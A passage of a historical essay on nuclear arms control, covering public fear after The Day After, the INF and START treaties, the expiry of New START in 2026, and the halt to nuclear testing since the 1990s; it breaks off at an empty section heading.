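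Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking about other things. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the film and afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and more of them intended to do something about it. But they were also less confident that their own actions could help prevent a war, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less desire to survive. Many of these changes appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to publicity around the film. Other news may have contributed, since American missiles were arriving in West Germany at about the same time.

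The two studies are compatible. The film made people think and worry more about nuclear war without changing what they wanted the government to do. Some of that worry was hopelessness, which does little to help a protest movement.

Reagan had watched the film at Camp David in October. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film and the other events of that autumn produced a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. The rest of the diary entry, which Mental Floss reprints, supports this view less. Reagan concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, and he kept to his plan to deploy the missiles.

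### From the zero option to Able Archer

Reagan had made his main proposal about the European missiles two years earlier, on 18 November 1981. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Wittner says that West European governments, under pressure from protesters at home, had pressed for such an offer, and that it was meant to dampen the protests. NATO hawks, including the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, accepted it because they expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles already in place to stop the deployment of missiles that had not yet arrived.

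Reagan probably meant the offer sincerely. Beth Fischer, a contributor to Gassert and colleagues' volume, once argued that he reversed course on nuclear weapons in 1983 and 1984, but she now thinks he had wanted to abolish them all along. Officials could see the offer as a way to quiet the marchers while the president saw it as a first step towards abolition.

The Soviet Union did refuse. In November 1983 the first American missiles arrived in Europe despite the marches, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva. Relations were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In early November NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Physics World reports that the Soviets suspected the exercise was a cover for preparing a real war.

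Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. A secret American review in 1990 treated the danger as serious, but some historians who have since worked in East European archives find little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack. The public heard nothing about the scare at the time, so any influence it had on policy came through fear among elites.

In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech that called for a world without nuclear weapons. The film and the war scare, which came shortly before the speech, cannot have started the change, because as early as April 1982 he had said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and had told protesters that he was with them. The freeze campaign was near its height at the time. In October 1983, before Able Archer, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to the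 Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Shultz later recalled "feeling political pressure" over the missiles. Protest therefore probably affected how and when Reagan spoke about disarmament more than what he believed.

Reagan's fear of nuclear war also made a treaty harder to reach. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Soviet leaders feared that it would let the United States attack without suffering retaliation, or even let it attack from space.

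### Gorbachev, Reykjavik and the untied package

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to end the arms race, which he thought dangerous and ruinous for the economy. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of the long-range arsenals.

The plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton trace it to studies in 1968 and 1972 of how a war in Europe would go. Soviet plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but on a nuclear battlefield they could not have advanced even 50, and most would have died of radiation poisoning. The generals expected that without nuclear weapons, the Soviet bloc's larger armies would have the advantage, and they would also be rid of the Pershing II. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who led the General Staff, drafted the proposal out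 of both military interest and a well-founded fear.

Many American officials dismissed it as propaganda, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". The remark suggests he was thinking of public opinion as well as his own hopes for abolition.

In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev accepted the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe and dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French weapons, but only as part of a package that also covered long-range missiles and limits on SDI. Reagan would not accept the limits, and the meeting ended without an agreement. The National Security Archive concluded from documents it later published that abolition would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side yet had.

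Gorbachev untied the package four months later. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes a memorandum that his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote on 25 February 1987, the day before the Soviet leadership made the decision. Yakovlev argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that only a bold offer would produce any agreement before he left office. He also warned that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its image in Europe, and that a concession on missiles would repair some of the harm. He said little about the military balance. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made the same point about European opinion at the leadership's meeting.

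Gorbachev made more concessions. In April Shultz asked for the treaty to cover the new SS-23 missile, which the Soviets had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev agreed while Akhromeyev was out of the room. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". In May a young West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

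Western conservatives were unhappy too. Thatcher and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, feared that without the American missiles NATO could not deter the larger Soviet-bloc armies. But their governments had endorsed the zero option for years, and voters liked it. Shultz wrote that withdrawing the American offer would have been "political dynamite". In August Kohl agreed to give up West Germany's own 72 shorter-range Pershings.

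### Missiles destroyed and factories watched

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

| Range | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
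| Above 1,000 km | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 169 Pershing IA | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The missiles the treaty banned made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the US and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each side remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. Larger cuts came in the 1990s.

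The treaty provided for five types of on-site inspection, which together went much further than anything the two countries had accepted before. Inspectors checked each side's declared numbers, watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed, and they could visit listed sites at short notice. For 13 years, each country also kept up to 30 inspectors living outside a missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the Americans had insisted on this because the Votkinsk plant, which had made the SS-20, now made a long-range missile that looked very similar.

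In 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow seven inspections a year. In 1987 Soviet negotiators offered inspections "anytime, anywhere", which was more than the United States would accept. The treaty's complete ban on the missiles helps explain the change. Inspectors did not have to count the missiles at a base, because finding even one after the deadline would prove a violation. Revealing the missiles' locations also did little to expose the Soviet Union to attack, since it was about to destroy them. This eased the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, although a more secretive Soviet leader might still have refused.

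### Why the two governments agreed

Wittner's argument that the protesters influenced the treaty is stronger for Washington than for Moscow. Protest encouraged the zero option, and public support then made it very hard to withdraw. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, said, "We had to take yes for an answer." Meyer adds that the Reagan administration returned to arms control because of the movement, which gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. None of this explains why the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 the terms it had rejected in 1981.

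For that, Wittner points to Gorbachev's frequent meetings with Western activists and calls him a convert to the movement. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), makes a related argument about scientists. Soviet and Western researchers had met for decades to discuss arms control, and in a highly centralised state a few well-placed advisers could change policy once a leader was willing to listen. The records partly support him. Savranskaya and Blanton credit the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev with helping to persuade Gorbachev that SDI would not work, which removed his main reason for holding up a missile treaty. Andrei Sakharov, recently returned from internal exile, also publicly called for a separate agreement. But the foreigners behind Yakovlev's memorandum were former American officials such as Henry Kissinger, not peace activists. They had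 visited Moscow that month and advised the Soviets to negotiate each issue separately.

Supporters of the Western build-up argue that the new missiles forced Moscow to bargain. Some of their best evidence is Gorbachev's private description of the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple". The missiles clearly gave him a reason to want a treaty, and if the marchers had stopped the deployment, the United States would have had much less to trade. But the Soviets immediately responded to the deployment by leaving the talks, and Anatoly Dobrynin, their long-serving ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had backfired. SDI fits the argument even less well, because Gorbachev made concessions after he had stopped fearing it.

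Change inside the Soviet Union best explains the timing. Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to Gorbachev, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race "at all costs", because the country could not recover under that burden. He added that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed. Economic strain alone does not explain this treaty, since medium-range missiles were a small part of the arsenal and destroying them was expensive. Gorbachev saw the treaty as a first step toward larger cuts.

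Protest probably played a real but limited part in the treaty. It helped bring about the zero option, an extreme offer, and kept it open until Gorbachev came to power and was willing to accept it. The American missiles gave him a reason to accept. Without him, Moscow might have kept rejecting the zero option, as many of the people who drafted it intended.

### The end of the treaty

The INF Treaty lasted 32 years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it by developing a new medium-range missile, and Russia denied the accusation. Both governments also disliked being bound by the treaty while China, which had never signed it, built such missiles. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russia declared a moratorium on deploying medium-range missiles, then abandoned it in August 2025.

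No marches like those of 1983 followed. Gassert and colleagues describe a "short-lived outcry" and note that few Europeans seemed to worry about the return of the missiles. Climate change, migration and then the pandemic took up their attention. The treaty had kept the missiles out of Europe long after most people stopped fearing them, but when the two governments lost interest in it, no large movement remained to defend it. In February 2020 French president Emmanuel Macron was still complaining that Europeans had failed to notice the danger.

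## The cuts in nuclear arsenals after 1991 and the end of treaty limits in 2026

The missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated were a small part of the superpowers' arsenals. Much deeper cuts followed, and by the start of 2026 the world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986. Governments made most of these cuts after the antinuclear marches had ended, and made some of the largest with no treaty in force. The last treaty limits lapsed in February 2026, when most Americans told pollsters they worried about nuclear war.

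### When the warheads went

Nobody outside the governments concerned knows the exact warhead totals. The researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen spent decades estimating them, and CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reprints their yearly figures. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an estimate for January 2026. Both sets of figures include the stockpile, meaning all warheads held for military use, and retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

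| Period | Warheads at start | Warheads at end | Share of the total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1991 | 70,481 | 53,562 | 29% | 3,400 |
| 1991 to 2000 | 53,562 | 32,632 | 36% | 2,300 |
| 2000 to 2009 | 32,632 | 23,100 | 16% | 1,100 |
| 2009 to 2026 | 23,100 | 12,187 | 19% | 600 |

The first row shows the fastest fall, before any treaty had cut long-range weapons, but it is also the least reliable. In Norris and Kristensen's figures, the Soviet and then Russian total falls by exactly 2,000 every year from 1986 to 1996, which looks like an assumption rather than a count. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts "the overwhelming portion of the reduction" in the 1990s, but the older figures put 46 per cent of it between 1990 and 2000.

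American figures give much firmer dates. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists the official stockpile at the end of each September. It leaves out retired warheads, so it shows when the armed forces retired weapons, which could be years before technicians dismantled them.

| Period | US stockpile at start | US stockpile at end | Share of the fall from 1986 to 2023 |
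|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1990 | 23,317 | 21,392 | 10% |
| 1990 to 1994 | 21,392 | 10,979 | 53% |
| 1994 to 2003 | 10,979 | 10,027 | 5% |
| 2003 to 2007 | 10,027 | 5,709 | 22% |
| 2007 to 2023 | 5,709 | 3,748 | 10% |

The American stockpile dropped from 19,008 warheads to 13,708 between September 1991 and September 1992, more than a quarter of its total decline. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* notes that the vast majority of the cuts came under George H. W. Bush and his son George W. Bush. Neither president faced a sizable disarmament movement.

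Public fear of nuclear war had peaked before the cuts. In the mid-1980s about a fifth of Gallup respondents named war or nuclear war as the country's most important problem, and by 1990 hardly anyone did. The American stockpile grew slightly while fear was high, from 23,208 warheads in 1981 to 23,575 in 1987, then halved in the four years after 1990.

The protests of the early 1980s may still have contributed to the cuts. Reagan proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, a month before the great rally in New York, and talks began that June. This fits Knopf's finding that protest can put arms control on a government's agenda. But the talks took nine years to produce a treaty, and the largest single cut did not come from them.

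The end of the Cold War explains both trends better. As hostility faded, the public had less reason to fear nuclear war, and governments had less reason to fear each other. The cuts of the early 1990s therefore owe more to this decline in governments' fear of each other than to greater fear of nuclear weapons. Jervis saw fear of the rival as the main obstacle to restraint.

### What START I counted

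Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, later known as START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers, those with the range to strike the other's homeland. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of 308 heavy SS-18s, ten-warhead missiles that American planners saw as the main threat to their missile silos.

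The treaty used counting rules to calculate each side's total under the 6,000-warhead limit. Satellites can photograph silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators assigned a number to each type of missile. Every SS-18 counted as ten warheads and every American Minuteman III as three. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold, so a hundred bombers with 16 bombs each would use up only 100 of the 6,000 while carrying 1,600 weapons. American bombers equipped for cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though some could carry 20.

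Each side could therefore keep thousands more weapons than the headline limit. The negotiators deliberately undercounted the weapons on bombers to steer both countries away from fast missiles. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

Inspectors could visit bases to check that a missile held no more warheads than its assigned number. The two governments also agreed to share the radio signals that missiles sent back during test flights, which helped each side work out what the other's missiles could do. But neither government had to destroy any warheads. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) notes that arms control agreements have traditionally not covered warheads in storage or tactical weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield.

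START I entered into force only in December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it and four successor states had to join. By then, the American stockpile had fallen by more than half from its 1986 level.

### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners tried to seize power. They held Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea for three days and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The coup failed but left the Soviet Union close to collapse, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across several republics.

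On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles, and would remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond, but did not wait for its answer. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Bush announced further American cuts in January 1992, and a day later Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, added to Gorbachev's commitments.

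No treaty recorded these promises and no inspectors checked them, which is partly why they worked so quickly. START I had taken nine years to negotiate, while Bush's staff prepared the first announcement in about three weeks. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the number of American tactical weapons has since fallen by more than 90 per cent. Russia withdrew and dismantled many of its own, but American officials have long complained that it did not make all the cuts it had promised. Without inspections, the United States could not prove a breach or demand a remedy. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has about 1,794 tactical weapons, against roughly 200 American ones.

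The 1991 cuts are a doubtful example of coordinated restraint. Many of the American weapons had lost their purpose. Nuclear shells fired from West Germany would have landed in East Germany, and by late 1991 the two were one country inside NATO. Bush said in his speech that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat. The United States would probably have scrapped the shells whatever Moscow did. The cuts to weapons at sea are a better example of reciprocity, although American naval officers did not much like those weapons.

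Fear had more influence on Bush's timing. He and his advisers wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to bring scattered Soviet warheads back to secure sites while he still had the authority to order it.

### Fear of stray weapons

American officials, who had worried about a strong Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, now worried that a weak one might lose track of its weapons, or that unpaid guards and scientists might sell them. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, flew to Moscow soon after the coup and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept command of the nuclear forces throughout it. Gorbachev said he had, but Nunn was not convinced.

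The American public largely did not share this alarm. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union that autumn, but dropped the plan because voters in a recession disliked the idea of helping an old enemy. Nunn then joined Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, and they briefed colleagues on what might happen to the warheads. In late November the Senate approved $400 million in aid by 86 votes to 8. This is one of the clearest cases of elite fear changing government policy, because the worried senators reversed the outcome within weeks despite public opposition.

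The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for secure railway wagons, storage sites and guards, and for crews who dismantled bombers, submarines and missile silos. By 2013 it had helped remove more than 7,600 strategic warheads from service. Russia let the main agreement behind the programme expire that year because it needed the money less and disliked admitting Americans to its military sites.

Much of the early effort went into Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons by Country* says Ukraine inherited about 1,700 strategic and 2,883 tactical warheads, more than Britain, France and China had together. Other sources count about 1,900 strategic warheads. Kazakhstan had more than 1,000 warheads, and Belarus had fewer than 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Moscow had removed the tactical weapons by mid-1992. McNiesh (2013), in *The History of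 Global Nuclear Stockpiles*, records that all three states agreed to return the rest to Russia, and that Ukraine was the last to agree, in 1994. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Belarus and Ukraine in 1996.

Ukraine had physical custody of its missiles but not the codes to launch them. Its parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would not have nuclear weapons, partly because the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Some politicians later wanted to keep the missiles as protection from Russia. The government gave them up in exchange for reactor fuel, American money and a memorandum, signed in Budapest in December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022, and other governments that might consider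 disarming have surely noticed.

Disarmament also earned Russia money. In October 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested that the United States buy the uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and use it as fuel in power stations. Bomb uranium contains about 90 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while reactor fuel needs only 4 or 5 per cent, so a tonne of bomb uranium diluted with weakly enriched uranium makes about 29 tonnes of fuel. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb uranium over two decades, enough for 20,000 warheads at the usual estimate of 25 kilograms each.

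Russia earned about $17 billion from the agreement, and for years this fuel produced around a tenth of American electricity. Because both governments gained, the agreement lasted through quarrels over NATO's expansion and the war in Kosovo. But when uranium prices fell in the late 1990s, Russia stopped deliveries, and Congress spent $325 million to rescue the deal. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia did not want another contract on the same terms because it could by then earn more by selling ordinary enrichment services.

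### From START II to New START

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles tempt an enemy to strike first because one attacking warhead can destroy several. An attacker who aims two warheads at each of 50 silos uses 100 warheads, and can hope to destroy 500 if each silo holds a ten-warhead missile but only 50 if each missile has one warhead.

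Russia would have given up more than the United States under START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Its best weapons were large land-based missiles, while the United States kept most of its warheads on submarines, where START II still allowed several per missile. The US Senate approved START II in 1996, but the Russian parliament delayed until 2000 and then made its approval depend on the United States staying in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from that treaty in June 2002. Russia announced the next day that START II no longer bound it, so the ban never took effect.

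Bush disliked long negotiations and detailed rules. In November 2001 he announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, whatever Russia did. Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, wanted a signed agreement, and they signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. The treaty was about 500 words long and set the same range for both countries. It included no counting rules or inspections of its own, and it did not require either country to destroy any weapons. Each side had to meet the limit on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

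The American stockpile nonetheless fell by 43 per cent between 2003 and 2007. The treaty did not require this, since it covered only deployed warheads and a government could comply by moving warheads into storage. The administration had concluded that it did not need so many weapons. These cuts are good evidence that states limit arms they no longer want.

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, brought back detailed verification. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The two governments now counted the actual warheads on each missile, though they still counted each bomber as one warhead. They exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when they moved a weapon.

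Each country could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened its nose and let them count the warheads under soft covers that hid the design. This eased the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because satellites had located the silos long before and the inspectors learned little that would help an attack.

To win Senate approval of New START, Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the factories and laboratories that maintain American warheads. Kennedy had made a similar bargain with his generals over the 1963 test ban. New START limited only deployed strategic warheads, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate make up a third of both the American and Russian totals.

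### How the limits ended

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years in early 2021, the longest extension it allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. In August 2022 it refused to readmit American inspectors, and on 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier.

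Russia's suspension of the treaty was an unusually direct expression of the fear of inspection. Both governments said they would still keep to the treaty's limits. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The United States stopped sharing its data in response to the suspension, and after that neither side could be sure what the other was doing.

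In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits, without inspections, for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump turned the offer down, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were holding no talks and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

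The United States had serious reasons to refuse the one-year moratorium. Without inspections, Russia could have cheated by adding warheads to its missiles, and the ceiling agreed in 2010 was set without taking China into account. But a one-year moratorium would have done the United States little harm. Both countries can now put more warheads on missiles they already have (The Washington Times, 2026), which would be far faster than building new missiles.

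### China's build-up and the cost of new weapons

China had about 250 warheads in 2013 and about 620 in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda expect the number to keep growing, and the US Defense Department has predicted about 1,000 by 2030. China has built three large fields of missile silos and loaded more than 100 of the silos. It has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though many may be empty. Almost all its warheads are in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed.

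Chinese leaders have not explained the build-up. The most likely motive is fear that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could together destroy or block a small nuclear force. American planners fear having to deter two large nuclear powers at once. Both fears are reasonable, and each gives the other side a reason to build more weapons.

Countries other than China are also adding weapons. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. The rise therefore began while New START was fully in force, mostly in countries the treaty did not bind. The world total still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled.

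High costs have not stopped the governments from developing new weapons either. In April 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. The new Sentinel missile will cost about 81 per cent more than planned and arrive at least four years late. Russia's heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. Costs helped push Gorbachev towards arms control, but the current expense and technical problems have delayed new weapons without leading to any agreement to limit them.

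### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. In a joint declaration, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

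They set no date, venue or agenda for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that they announced no talks on reducing arsenals. They also did not revive the New START limits or agree to resume sharing data. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

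Trump wants the United States, Russia and China to cut their arsenals. He told Fox News that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. "You only need about ten," he said, but he called deep reductions "a hard thing". Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons over time, which has been China's position for decades. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that China has refused three-way reductions because it has some 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Russia offered to keep the old limits but has long argued that any wider treaty should also count British and French weapons.

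The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. This may be a small shift in China's position, but the offer Trump described to Fox News suggests that the condition still holds in some form.

The record of such declarations is poor. Leaders can agree that nuclear war would be a disaster without agreeing on how to make it less likely. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the five established nuclear powers issued the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Their standing dialogue on nuclear matters, which began in 2010, has produced no limits. Since 2025, Trump has also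 threatened to resume nuclear testing.

### Worry without pressure

Many Americans were worried about nuclear war when New START lapsed, so public indifference does not explain the lapse. In November 2025 YouGov found that 46 per cent thought the country likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and about two-thirds were worried about experiencing one. Issues & Insights' *As U.S.-Russia Nuke Deal Expires, 2/3 Of U.S. Voters ‘Concerned’* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of voters were concerned about nuclear war as the treaty expired in February 2026. These figures may be lower than those in the poll of late 1981, though the questions differ too much for a close comparison, but they are high enough to show that widespread worry does not by itself protect a treaty.

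The worry had little political effect. One pollster told The Hill (2022) that for Americans nuclear war had become "kind of an abstract fear", compared with the price of petrol. In June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup (2026) named an economic issue as the country's most important problem. No national campaign comparable to the freeze turned the worry into votes or asked candidates where they stood on New START.

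Many people also feared other countries' weapons more than their own. Soon after the invasion of Ukraine, Fox and Fingerhut reported for the Associated Press that about nine in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that Putin might use a nuclear weapon there. Eight in ten now call preventing the spread of nuclear weapons a very important goal, which Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026) said could help Trump make the case for the war against Iran. Such fear may lead voters to support an attack or a larger arsenal as readily as a treaty.

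The war in Ukraine, distrust between Washington and Moscow, and China's build-up are the main reasons the limits ended. Weak public pressure made it easier for Trump to let them expire. In 1987 Shultz had feared that withdrawing the zero option would be politically damaging, but rejecting Putin's offer of a one-year moratorium did Trump very little harm at home. Had voters cared more, Trump might well have accepted the offer, since it needed no Senate vote. But American voters could not have made Putin readmit inspectors or brought Xi into a treaty.

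## The halt to all nuclear tests since the 1990s

The 1963 test ban drove American, Soviet and British tests underground, where they continued for almost three more decades. Between 1990 and 1996 all five established nuclear powers stopped testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has held six tests, the last in September 2017. No country has openly set off a nuclear explosion since. The halt has outlasted New START and every other treaty limit on the American and Russian arsenals, although the treaty that bans all tests has never entered into force.

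### Protest in Kazakhstan and the Soviet moratorium

The Soviet Union held 456 tests at its site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). In February 1989, radioactive gas escaped from underground tests there. That month the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, a candidate for the new Soviet parliament, went on television and called for a protest meeting instead of giving a campaign speech. Thousands came and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the main American and Soviet test sites. It gathered more than a million signatures. Moscow had reportedly planned 18 tests for 1989 but carried out only seven.

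The last test at Semipalatinsk was in October 1989, and the last Soviet test was a year later on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, closed the Semipalatinsk site on 29 August 1991, days after the failed coup in Moscow. On 5 October, Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium on testing in his speech responding to Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons.

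Public fear restrained testing more directly here than anywhere else. People were afraid of a particular harm near their homes, and the government stopped the tests that caused it. But the movement also drew on Kazakh resentment of rule from Moscow, and it faced a government that was losing its authority. Gorbachev also needed little persuading. He had stopped all Soviet tests from August 1985 to February 1987 and asked the United States to join him, but the Reagan administration held more than 20 tests in that time.

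### The American law of 1992

The second Soviet halt had more effect in Washington than the first. France suspended its own tests in April 1992, and that autumn Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to check the safety of existing warheads, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked these limits but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas.

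Bill Clinton, who succeeded Bush in January 1993, extended the halt and carried out none of the 15 tests. The last American test had taken place on 23 September 1992. British testing ended too, because Britain used the American site in Nevada.

Surviving groups from the freeze campaign lobbied for the law, but by then few Americans named nuclear war as a leading problem. The main change since 1985 was that the United States no longer had a Soviet rival to arm against. In July 1992, before Congress acted, Bush had said that the country would no longer conduct tests to develop new types of warhead.

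### France's last tests

In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, agreed to make it permanent. In return, the nuclear powers promised to complete a full test ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). China conducted a nuclear test within days. In June Jacques Chirac, the new French president, announced eight tests at the Mururoa and Fangataufa atolls in French Polynesia.

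People around the world protested against the French tests. Shoppers in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and northern Europe boycotted French wine and other goods. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, and after the first test in September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport. Polls found that most French people also opposed the tests. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that the French and Chinese plans for more tests strained the treaty talks.

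France carried out six of the eight planned tests, and Chirac declared them over on 29 January 1996. He had said from the start that France would then sign a full ban. The tests had also met their main aims of proving a new submarine warhead and collecting data for computer simulations. The boycotts therefore stopped two tests at most.

The outcry may have had more influence on what France did next. In August 1995, at its height, France backed a test ban with no exception for small explosions, and the United States did the same a day later. In March 1996 France accepted a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the South Pacific. It then dismantled its test site, which no other established nuclear power has done, and ratified the test ban in 1998. A government concerned only with its warheads would have had little reason to give up the site.

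### What the treaty forbids

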